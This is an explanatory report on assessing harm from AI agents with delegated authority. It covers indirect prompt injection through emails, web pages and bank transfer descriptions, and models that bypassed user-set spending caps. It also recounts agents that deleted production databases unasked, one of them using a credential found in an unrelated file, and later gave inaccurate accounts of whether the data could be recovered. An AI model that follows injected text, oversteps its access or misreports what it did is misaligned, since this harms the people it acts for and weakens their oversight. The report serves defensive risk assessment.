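# Impact assessment for AI agents with delegated authority: consequences, reversibility and downstream effects

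## What has to be weighed when an AI agent can be exploited

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to take actions as well as produce text. Organisations give agents the authority to answer customers, change records and pay bills. Impact assessment means working out beforehand what harm could come of that authority. An attacker who gains control of an agent gains roughly the powers its owner gave it, and an agent that makes a mistake can do harm with the same powers. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security staff, classes both as "rogue actions", meaning operations that depart from what the user wanted, whether because the model made an error or because the agent read malicious text.

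### Where an agent's authority comes from

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model a description of the situation and a list of tools, the model writes a request to use one of them, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the same cycle as observing, deciding and acting. Each request is a tool call, which specifies the tool and details such as which file to read, where to send an email or how much to pay.

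The software an agent connects to normally requires proof of who is making a request. A mail server or a bank's payment system checks for a credential, which may be a password but is often a token, a string of characters accepted in place of a password. Some organisations create a separate account for the agent. In other cases, a user connects a personal mailbox or calendar, and the agent acts with that user's permissions. An agent's delegated authority is everything this access lets it do for its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term also covers anything the agent can reach with credentials it finds while working, such as a password left in a file.

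AI agents often have broader permissions than their tasks require. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, mentions a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Ordinary software has also held excessive permissions for decades, but SANS, a security training organisation, points out that a traditional service account has a fixed scope, while natural-language text steers what an agent does with its access. That text may come from someone other than the person the agent is working for.

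### Instructions from strangers

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any fetched email or web page as one stream. Unlike a database engine, it does not handle commands and data as different kinds of thing, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may well comply.

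Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, treating them as if they came from its principal. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and database records among the possible places. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), which credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration in 2023, calls the result an authority mismatch, in which the source of the text directs the agent without having the right to do so.

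Security engineers call this sort of failure a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and staff had given it permission to write in its own directory so that it could save them. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing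 records.

Every check in that story passed. The compiler held authority from both its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. SC Media observes that tools validate credentials but not intent, so an agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's bank token is in much the same position.

Hardy proposed a repair in which the user passes the compiler, along with the request, an object that both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it, so the compiler never uses its own permission. David C argues that no such repair exists for language models because they are "inherently confusable", and that designers should therefore limit what a confused agent can do. The post repeats a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.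 The rule is good, but many useful agents break it by design. An agent that pays invoices arriving by email must both read strangers' text and be able to pay, unless its builders split those two jobs between separate systems.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong payment

If a chatbot with no tools follows an instruction hidden in a poisoned web page, it can write something false or offensive. The user may believe it or close the window.

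Even an assistant that cannot make transfers can be exploited to cause harm. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test on the assistant of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a target €0.02 and put an injected instruction in the transfer's description. When the customer asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetched that description and delivered a phishing message inside the bank's own app. The customer would have lost money only by falling for the message. If the assistant could also make transfers, an attacker would not need to deceive the customer.

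The flaw is the same in both systems, but the damage depends on the tools. David C says the most damage possible is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Agents are also worse in two other ways. Their actions can have effects after the session ends, as *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* notes, whereas a bad answer usually has no lasting effect. The user may also never find out what the agent did. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which an attack generally had to cause a harmful action and keep every sign of it out of the agent's reply. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent mail marks an email about a critical deadline as read, then leaves it out of a normal-looking summary.

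### A small firm's accounts agent

A fictional joinery workshop with a dozen employees uses an agent to handle its bills. The agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, and it can answer emails. It keeps a record of each supplier, with bank details and usual amounts, from one day to the next. It holds a token for the workshop's bank account and can pay up to $10,000 at a time without anyone's approval. On Fridays it writes a summary for the part-time bookkeeper.

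A fraudster finds out who supplies the workshop's timber and emails an invoice for $6,200 in the supplier's name, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent reads the invoice as part of its job, changes the bank details in the supplier record, and pays because the amount is within the usual range. The bank's system sends the money because the token is valid and the sum is under the limit. Friday's summary lists a $6,200 timber payment, which looks normal to the bookkeeper. Two weeks later a genuine invoice for $5,800 arrives, and the agent pays that to the fraudster too, because the record still has the false bank details. The workshop has now lost $12,000 and still owes its supplier $5,800. The workshop learns of the fraud when the supplier calls to ask for its money.

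A plain lie about a bank account is enough to exploit an agent, without any hidden instruction, and it works on people too. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* cites the Australian Cyber Security Centre on why such fraud so often targets small businesses, which tend to approve payments and account changes on the basis of trust and email, with no independent check. An injected instruction can also help the fraudster hide the payment, for instance by keeping it out of Friday's summary. Criminals have begun to combine lies with injected instructions. In October 2026, the email-security company Sublime Security described an invoice fraud campaign that included prompt injection aimed at email agents. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the invoices were for around $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers, with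 fabricated reply chains for the human reader and invisible text for any agent. This is good evidence that people attempt such attacks, but it doesn't show how often they work.

### Credible, severe, likely

The timber fraud is a credible consequence, meaning that one can describe a path from something an attacker controls (an email), through authority the agent actually has (the supplier record, the bank token), to the damage. When there is no attacker, the path starts with an ordinary error.

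Tracing how an attacker could cause a harm, rather than only imagining the worst outcome, can make an assessment either more or less severe. The fraudster could not use the workshop's agent to drain the accounts of the bank's other customers, because the agent's token opens only the workshop's account. Draining that account may be possible, however. The limit on each payment does not limit the number of payments, so unless the bank also enforces a daily total, a run of forged invoices could empty the account.

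It matters, too, what counts as a break in the path. A cap that the agent itself can raise does not. Nine of the ten frontier models that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). Nor does the thought that the model would probably notice the forgery. That is a claim about likelihood, how probable a harm is, and it leaves severity, how bad the harm would be if it happened, exactly where it was. Risk combines the two. (OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a formula called AIVSS for putting numbers on severity.)

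The evidence on likelihood changes quickly. In a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 8,648 of about 272,000 attacks on 13 models succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now old. Unlike a real fraudster, the attackers could also see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The figures are therefore an upper bound on the success rate of single-turn attacks, and weak evidence of how often real attacks succeed.

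Later models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, and in 2.0% of cases on a broader test that allowed 15 attempts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. For the older model, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed straight into the chat, against 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that the agent processes. The accounts agent is exposed to hidden attacks through its mailbox. The two tests used different attacks, however, so the route alone does not explain the gap in failure rates.

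Even a low success rate per message can be a serious risk, because a fraudster can easily send many emails. If every forged message had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 200 of them would give the fraudster a chance of 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one message will probably resist a near copy, so the 63% figure is only illustrative.

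How likely an agent is to be attacked also depends on what attackers are after. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections they had been seeing in the wild tried to fool AI security tools into passing a bad email as safe. By July the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The workshop's agent was probably a less likely target in the spring of 2026 than in the autumn, even though its code had not changed. The amount it could lose stayed the same, and would change only if its authority did.

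### Five questions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but do not define the three. An assessor can get further with five plainer questions, which suit an agent awaiting deployment as well as an incident that has already happened:

1. What may the agent do?
2. Can someone falsify the data it relies on?
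3. Who acts on its output?
4. What lies downstream?
5. What can be undone, by whom and how fast?

An agent's permissions, rather than its job description, determine what it can do. The workshop's owner would say that the agent pays suppliers, but the token permits a payment of up to $10,000 to any account, and the mailbox lets the agent write to anybody in the workshop's name. The agent's reach, which many sources call its "blast radius", is the set of systems, data and people that this authority can affect.

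Anyone can email the workshop, so the invoices it receives may be falsified. The agent's own supplier record was safe until the agent copied a false account number into it. Outsiders can even partly control what appears in a bank's transaction history, as the two-cent transfer to the Bunq customer showed.

The bank acts on the accounts agent's payment orders at once, while the bookkeeper acts on its Friday summary. Whether the summary protects the workshop depends on what the bookkeeper compares it with. Ringing the supplier on a known number would expose the fraud, but reading the summary alone would not, because the agent that made the error also wrote the summary.

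A downstream effect is a harm that arises beyond the system first affected, in connected systems, other organisations or later decisions. Here the timber supplier goes unpaid and may stop delivering, and the workshop may then miss a job it had promised to finish. In larger organisations, the harm can also reach other software. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, other agents gradually start to rely on a procurement agent's output, so whoever controls that agent can mislead the rest.

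People tend to lump together two remedies for a harmful action, restoration and compensation. Restoration returns a system exactly to its earlier state. Compensation is a later action that offsets a harm without erasing it, such as a refund. The bookkeeper can restore the supplier record in a minute if somebody kept the old version. The payment allows only compensation. The workshop can ask its bank to recover the money, but the outcome depends on the banks and on how soon the fraudster moves it on. If the agent had also emailed the fraudster a list of what the workshop pays each supplier, neither remedy would be possible, because nobody can make the fraudster forget the prices. Such an action is irreversible, meaning that no one can restore or compensate for its effects at acceptable cost. Speed matters most for the payment, and by the time the timber supplier calls, the first $6,200 has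 been gone for more than two weeks.

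## A deleted production database: authority and recovery at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. No attacker was involved, and the agent was part of the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

Some press coverage of the incident is wrong on points that matter to an assessor. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but the key was a token for Railway, which hosted the database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS allowed the agent production-level access, but by the founder's account nobody gave it any. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped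 a Company Database*, wrongly calls Cursor an Anthropic operation.

Two first-hand accounts are better sources. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, when the data still seemed lost. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides had an interest in how the story was told, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway wanted customers to keep connecting agents to its platform. The accounts include matching copies of the request the agent sent, but they differ on the token and the backups.

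### One request

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk where Railway stores a customer's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent needed a token to delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses customers use to reach a service) with Railway's command-line tool.

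The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token and an instruction to delete a volume, specified by its identifier. That volume held the live production database, which contained the rental firms' records. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway received the request through its API, which lets other programs send it instructions. Abdelwahab explains that the API has always carried out any request that came with a valid token, because the scripts that companies use to deploy software depend on it. Anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

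Railway's staff knew about the API route, although Abdelwahab's term for it, "legacy endpoint", suggests that it had been forgotten. On 13 April, eleven days before the incident, another customer reported using the same API call to remove one of two conflicting volumes and deleting the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated. The customer's post mentions no AI agent. People also make this mistake, and a delay before deletion would have protected them just as well.

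PocketOS did have one safeguard, a set of written instructions. Cursor gives its model standing instructions, and Crane's project had its own rules. Afterwards the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. (Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code.) Read literally, that rule did not cover a web request to a hosting company. A broader rule might have helped, but the model could still have broken it, and a written rule makes a deletion less likely without reducing the damage if one happens. Crane concludes that enforcement has to be built into the API and the token system.

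### What the token allowed

Crane intended the token for changing domains, but it allowed any action its owner could take on Railway. Crane says Railway didn't warn of this when it issued the token, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if anyone had known.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far Railway was responsible. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's full powers, and that nobody can restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed. An account token gives access to everything in a customer's account, a workspace token gives access to one team's workspace, and a project token can be limited to one environment, such as staging. Third-party apps can also ask a user for specific permissions. Crane's was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's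 process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave too much access.

Railway's *Public API* documentation supports what Abdelwahab said about environments and what Crane said about operations. A project token works in only one environment, but the page lists no read-only token and no token limited to changing domains. Customers had noticed the lack of read-only tokens. When mariocodesforfun asked about read-only access in Railway's forum, the answer was that a token inherits the access of the user who owns it. Another customer later asked for read-only tokens specifically for work with AI agents.

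The narrowest available token might not have saved the database. A token made for staging would have, but Crane probably needed one that covered production, because the domains that customers use normally belong to the live service. Nothing in Railway's documentation suggests that a project token for production cannot delete a production volume. A narrower token would still have kept the agent out of PocketOS's other environments and projects.

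Railway has given two accounts of how the agent got the token. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway's own *Changelog #0288* (2026) says that the agent found the token on a developer's machine, which agrees with Crane. The difference matters to lawyers but much less to an assessor, because an agent that can read a developer's files and send requests over the internet can use any credential in those files. A list of the accounts that PocketOS had set up for its agent would have missed this token, so an assessment should start with the files the agent can open.

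In sungkhum's Railway forum thread about the incident, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one participant thought customers would be fine as long as they kept production keys out of random files. That advice works only if customers know which keys are production keys, and Crane thought this one was for domains. Asking a token's owner what it is for therefore doesn't establish what it can do, but a harmless test may. Railway's documentation gives a short query that returns the account holder's name and email address but fails with a workspace or project token. If the query succeeds, the token gives access to the whole account.

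### Saturday at the rental counters

PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. Railway's volume backups are snapshots, and Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. A February 2026 version of Railway's documentation included the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Well before the incident, a customer called tlonny had raised the danger in the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and worried about accidentally wiping production and losing its backups too.

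The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. PocketOS loaded it, and the rental firms could work again, but without any reservations or new customers from the past three months. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the staff at the counter had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories held by Stripe, a payment processor. Stripe was still billing the newest customers, but they no longer had accounts in PocketOS's database, and Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

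All of these are downstream effects, and they fell on businesses that had never chosen Cursor or Railway and could not check either. The first customer was left without a booking less than a day after the agent's request. At no point in between could a person have reviewed the agent's output and stopped it, because only Railway's API acted on it.

Many reports, including Mallett's, give the length of the outage as 30 hours. The number seems to come from a post in which Crane gives a 30-hour timeline and complains that after more than 30 hours Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Those 30 hours run from the deletion to the writing of the post. The rental firms had no system at all for less time than that, since they were already working from the old backup when Crane wrote the post, but they lacked their recent data for longer.

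### How the data came back

According to Leib, that period ended on Sunday 26 April, when Crane announced that Cooper had been in touch and Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the announcement with the date 27 April, perhaps because of time zones. PocketOS had waited about two days, but Crane and Cooper agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

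It is unclear why the wait was so long, and Crane's post does not clarify it. Crane quotes Cooper's reply to a public message sent within ten minutes of discovering the loss, but later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

Abdelwahab's explanation of the recovery is also incomplete. He writes that the API call triggered a cascading delete, which extends to dependent records, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab states that PocketOS got all of its data back, but does not specify which of the two sets of backups it came from.

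The recovery is consistent with the lesson that most commentators drew, that a backup within reach of the same credential gives little protection. Whichever copy Railway used had existed all along, but the token could not destroy it. PocketOS could neither see that copy nor restore it, so recovery also depended on Railway's willingness to help. When antjanlaban asked, eleven days earlier, whether even a low-level snapshot existed, the employee's answer did not mention disaster backups, and the forum thread records no recovery. The two cases may have differed technically, but PocketOS's also had Cooper's personal attention, and Crane's post eventually drew more than 6.8 million views. On the morning of 24 April, a customer answering the fifth question (what can be undone, by whom and how fast) could not honestly have written that Railway would restore the data in 30 minutes.

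Although Railway recovered PocketOS's data, its guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns customers that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that only copies exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. It recommends scheduled exports, for instance every night. With a nightly export, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings.

Where the export goes matters as much as how often it runs. The guide suggests a separate storage bucket, either on Railway or with another provider. A bucket in the same Railway account would survive the deletion of a volume, but an account token like Crane's allows any action its owner is authorised to perform, presumably including emptying the bucket. Using another provider is therefore much better protection against the failure at PocketOS, as long as the password for that provider isn't stored in a file beside the Railway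 token.

Physical distance between copies does not give the same protection. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion under management, even though the fund had copies in more than one region, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) recounts. A backup with a different company saved the data. No AI agent was involved. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes an alternative design in which a storage service keeps its backups in a vault independent of the volume, and an administrator can turn on a setting that prevents their deletion. How much that setting protects against an agent depends on whether the agent's credential can turn it off.

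Railway changed its API within days. A volume deleted through the API now remains recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. This would have reduced PocketOS's disruption from a weekend to a few minutes. The delay does not cover wiped volumes, however. In May a customer lost production data by replacing a volume, and the reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, said that deleting a volume starts the 48-hour period but wiping it does not.

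### The agent's word on what is lost

The incident became famous for the explanation the agent gave when Crane asked for one. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked. It called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway reversed the deletion two days later.

A similar incident happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted the production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent described this as a catastrophic failure that had destroyed months of work, and told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. According to Lemkin's own posts, which LatestLY reprints,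 the agent said that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The agent could have found the correct answer by looking it up. The Stack, in a rather unsympathetic article about Lemkin's complaints, quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly covers database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from production ones automatically. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users on any plan can return a development database to a saved checkpoint, while production databases use a different recovery mechanism, which goes back seven days on one of the paid plans. Whether a deletion can be undone now depends on which database was affected, the customer's plan and how much time has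 passed.

In a third case, the deletion itself may not have happened. danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, had asked Railway's own agent why a database had crashed, and understood from its reply that it had erased the volume and created a new one. Railway's support bot looked at the screenshots and replied that both changes carried the status "Discarded", so the data should still be there. (The support bot is an automated system as well, and the thread does not record whether it was right.)

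An agent can misjudge this because a language model asked about a disaster it has just caused produces a plausible answer, and a confession of total loss is plausible. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes the same point about the PocketOS agent's explanation of its motives, which reads like remorse but is text generated from patterns and the conversation so far. The remark about staging fits the facts, so it may well be correct, but it is still a reconstruction, and the request that Railway received is far better evidence of what happened.

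In all three cases, the agent's report was apparently too pessimistic about recovery. This may be because people are more likely to post about a recovery that the agent had ruled out. The PocketOS agent had earlier made the opposite error when it assumed that its deletion could not affect production. An assessor should distrust both kinds of claim, because false optimism lets an agent go ahead, and false pessimism may lead the owner to give up or to overwrite data that was still recoverable. Other sources can also be wrong, as when Railway's interface gave PocketOS the wrong impression of its backups.

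A restoration that someone has carried out does count as evidence. Railway tells its customers to load a backup into a scratch database and record how long that took and how old the backup was. Those two figures cover most of the fifth question, and PocketOS would have learned from the backup's age that it stood to lose three months of data.

### Newer models, similar accidents

Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, but reports suggest that its successors still delete data they should not. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it. This time the backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Reddit user's report in September that Claude Code,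 Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds. At more than 400 files a second, a person watching could not have stopped it in time to save much.

These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to report a dramatic deletion than a session in which nothing went wrong. They show that agents on newer models can still mistake what they are deleting, but not how often this happens. The consequences differed mainly because permissions and backups differed, and the owners could have checked both beforehand.

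### From an accident to an attack

The PocketOS deletion is also relevant to deliberate attacks. A consequence is credible when there is a path that leads to it, and the accident proves the second half of that path, from the agent's authority to the damage. An agent on that machine could delete the production database with one request, and Railway would carry out the request whatever the reason behind it. If an attacker had planted instructions in something the agent read, the hijacked agent would have held the same token, and someone who stole the token would not have needed the agent.

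Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes any way for an outsider to steer this agent. An assessor would have to look for one in whatever the agent reads, such as bug reports, web pages and other people's code. The assessor also can't assume that a deliberate attack is as likely to cause a deletion as the agent's own mistake. Developers train models to resist instructions from strangers, but that training does nothing to stop a model from acting on its own bad idea, so an agent might mistakenly make a deletion that it would refuse if a web page told it to. Some attackers would also have no use for a deletion, although one who wanted a ransom might.

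The accident understates the worst case because the agent was not trying to do harm. It deleted one volume by mistake and stopped. An attacker with the same token could have picked the most valuable project in the account and targeted the backups first. An attacker could probably also have copied the rental firms' customer records, because Railway's documentation lists API functions for managing a project's variables, which can include the database's address and password, and for resetting database passwords. Neither account of the incident suggests that anyone did. If someone had, Railway's 30-minute restoration would have returned the bookings to PocketOS but left the attacker with a copy. The new 48-hour delay would not prevent such copying either.

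The attacker can also choose when to act. Crane discovered the loss almost immediately and wrote to Railway within ten minutes, and the rental firms would have reported it on Saturday morning anyway. Missing backups are harder to notice while the database is still running. If an attacker deleted only the backups on a Friday evening, the 48 hours would run out on Sunday evening, before a small company was back at work.

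## Which agent actions can be undone: reversibility classes and rollback

PocketOS learned what it could recover only after the loss had happened. An assessor needs to know this in advance for every tool an agent holds. Permissions don't provide that information, because a token determines only whether a call is allowed, not whether a mistaken call can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers a scale of five reversibility classes and software that assigns one to each tool call before it runs.

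### Five classes

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading a row in a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal puts the exact earlier state back | Recording a new version of a file in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Creating a database table, which a later command can remove | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
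| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No known remedy works | Sending a message to people outside the organisation | Never act alone |

A class describes what happens if the call works as requested, so the scale does not cover faulty tools. It also does not measure the size of the harm. A thank-you note to a supplier is R4 but harmless, while an order for the wrong timber may be R2 and still stop a workshop for a week. So Waghmare and Sufi do not offer reversibility as a replacement for severity.

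The software classifies each call by its details as well as the tool's name. A tool starts with the class of its broadest effect, and a rule can lower that class for a narrower use, such as when a file editor only previews a change. Such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that writes. The software assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise, and by default it asks for a person's approval for any call classed R2 or higher.

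### What exact restoration requires

A tool qualifies as R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. PocketOS did not meet the second condition, because a full copy of its data existed but only Railway could load it.

If someone kept the old version, the joinery workshop's supplier record meets all three conditions only until the agent uses it to pay an invoice. At that point, the bank has acted on the false account number. An action can become harder to undo over time even though the tool has not changed.

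Disclosure violates the condition about outsiders by definition. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. An organisation cannot lower that class by declaring that it has a backup.

This rule's boundary is unclear because many tools notify people as a side effect, as when moving a meeting sends an email to everyone invited. The scale excludes incidental notifications and classifies the call by whether the meeting can be moved back. Waghmare and Sufi concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance, and a strict assessor could reasonably rate many of these calls higher.

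### How far to trust a label

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. R4 makes up more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. Waghmare and Sufi prepared these draft labels with AI assistance. The percentages are of tools rather than calls, and an agent may read a thousand records for every message it sends.

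MCP already lets developers attach hints to a tool about whether it only reads data, whether it can make destructive changes, and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could. The result differed from their label for 118 tools, with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Ten tools labelled R4 had hints that translated to R0. An organisation that used the hints to decide when to ask for approval would skip it for 20 tools that require it under the registry, and ask for it for 41 that don't.

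Part of the gap is structural, because no combination of hints corresponds to R2. A hint that a tool is destructive doesn't specify who holds the backup, what a cancellation costs or when the chance to cancel expires. But the comparison can't show which side is right about a given tool, because nobody has established the correct answers.

The check of the paper's labels was weak, and the result was not reassuring. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor of the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI system's proposals. Some of those proposals were plainly wrong, including one that rated a browser search tool R0 and missed an option that makes the tool write a file.

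The review changed the registry's "restorable" ratings far more often than its "irreversible" ones. Of the 31 tools that the registry called exactly restorable (R1), the review left one in R1 and moved the other 30 to R2 or higher. Of the 34 tools in the sample that the registry called irreversible (R4), 30 stayed in R4. An assessor who finds a tool rated R1 should therefore test that rating before relying on it.

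### Replaying old attacks

To see how their software would affect a working agent, Waghmare and Sufi went through the calls in 2,158 recorded runs and counted the points at which the software would have stopped to ask for approval. The agents, which were not run again, were built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The recordings came from two public test suites: AgentDojo, which plants injected instructions in an agent's data, and τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers.

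Attacks reached their goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the attack could be linked to a particular call. The paper's software would have asked for approval before the call in all 29, compared with 18 under a simple rule of asking before every write.

The difference comes from a "session guard". Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could carry data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Visiting a web page is such a call because the requested address can contain data for the site's owner. All 11 extra catches depend on treating web visits this way, and all happened in one simulated setting, a Slack workspace. Counting a web visit as an ordinary read brought the figure back down to 18. The guard's perfect score is evidence that "read-only" tools can leak data, but it is not a detection rate.

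In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the plain rule. The total is still high. Of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. The replay cannot show whether a person would read later requests as carefully as earlier ones.

Backups also did little to reduce this burden. Saving a copy can turn a change to a private file into R1, which needs no approval. A simulation applied this to all 59 file additions in the recordings, but only 15 qualified. Fourteen of those were in runs with injected instructions, so backups removed only one approval request across all the ordinary runs.

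### Undoing a mistake without undoing a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out real actions on test files and databases and then tried to reverse them. In the simplest experiment, the test program saves a copy of a text file before an agent edits the original. If nobody changes the file after that edit, putting the copy back restores every byte.

In a second version of the example, a colleague edits a different paragraph after the agent has finished. Restoring the saved copy then removes both the agent's mistake and the colleague's edit. The file matches the saved copy, so anyone who checks the recovery against that copy will conclude that it succeeded.

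Two more careful procedures avoided the loss. One restores the saved copy only if the file has not changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. The other is a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and undoes only the agent's changes. The merge kept the colleague's paragraph. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

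A worse variant of this problem occurred in Git. A developer can undo a commit (a recorded version of a project) by telling Git to step back by one. This works if the agent's commit is still the latest. If a colleague has committed since, stepping back removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's mistake in place. In the experiment, the colleague's file survived on disk but was no longer in the project's history. A guard that first checks whose commit is the latest correctly blocked the rollback.

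The registry puts Git commits in R1 because the same step back restores the earlier state. With no colleague involved, this worked for ordinary commits. But when a commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, stepping back restored the files and lost the markers Git uses to recognize that a merge is under way. The R1 label was therefore wrong for that case, or at least for that method of undoing it.

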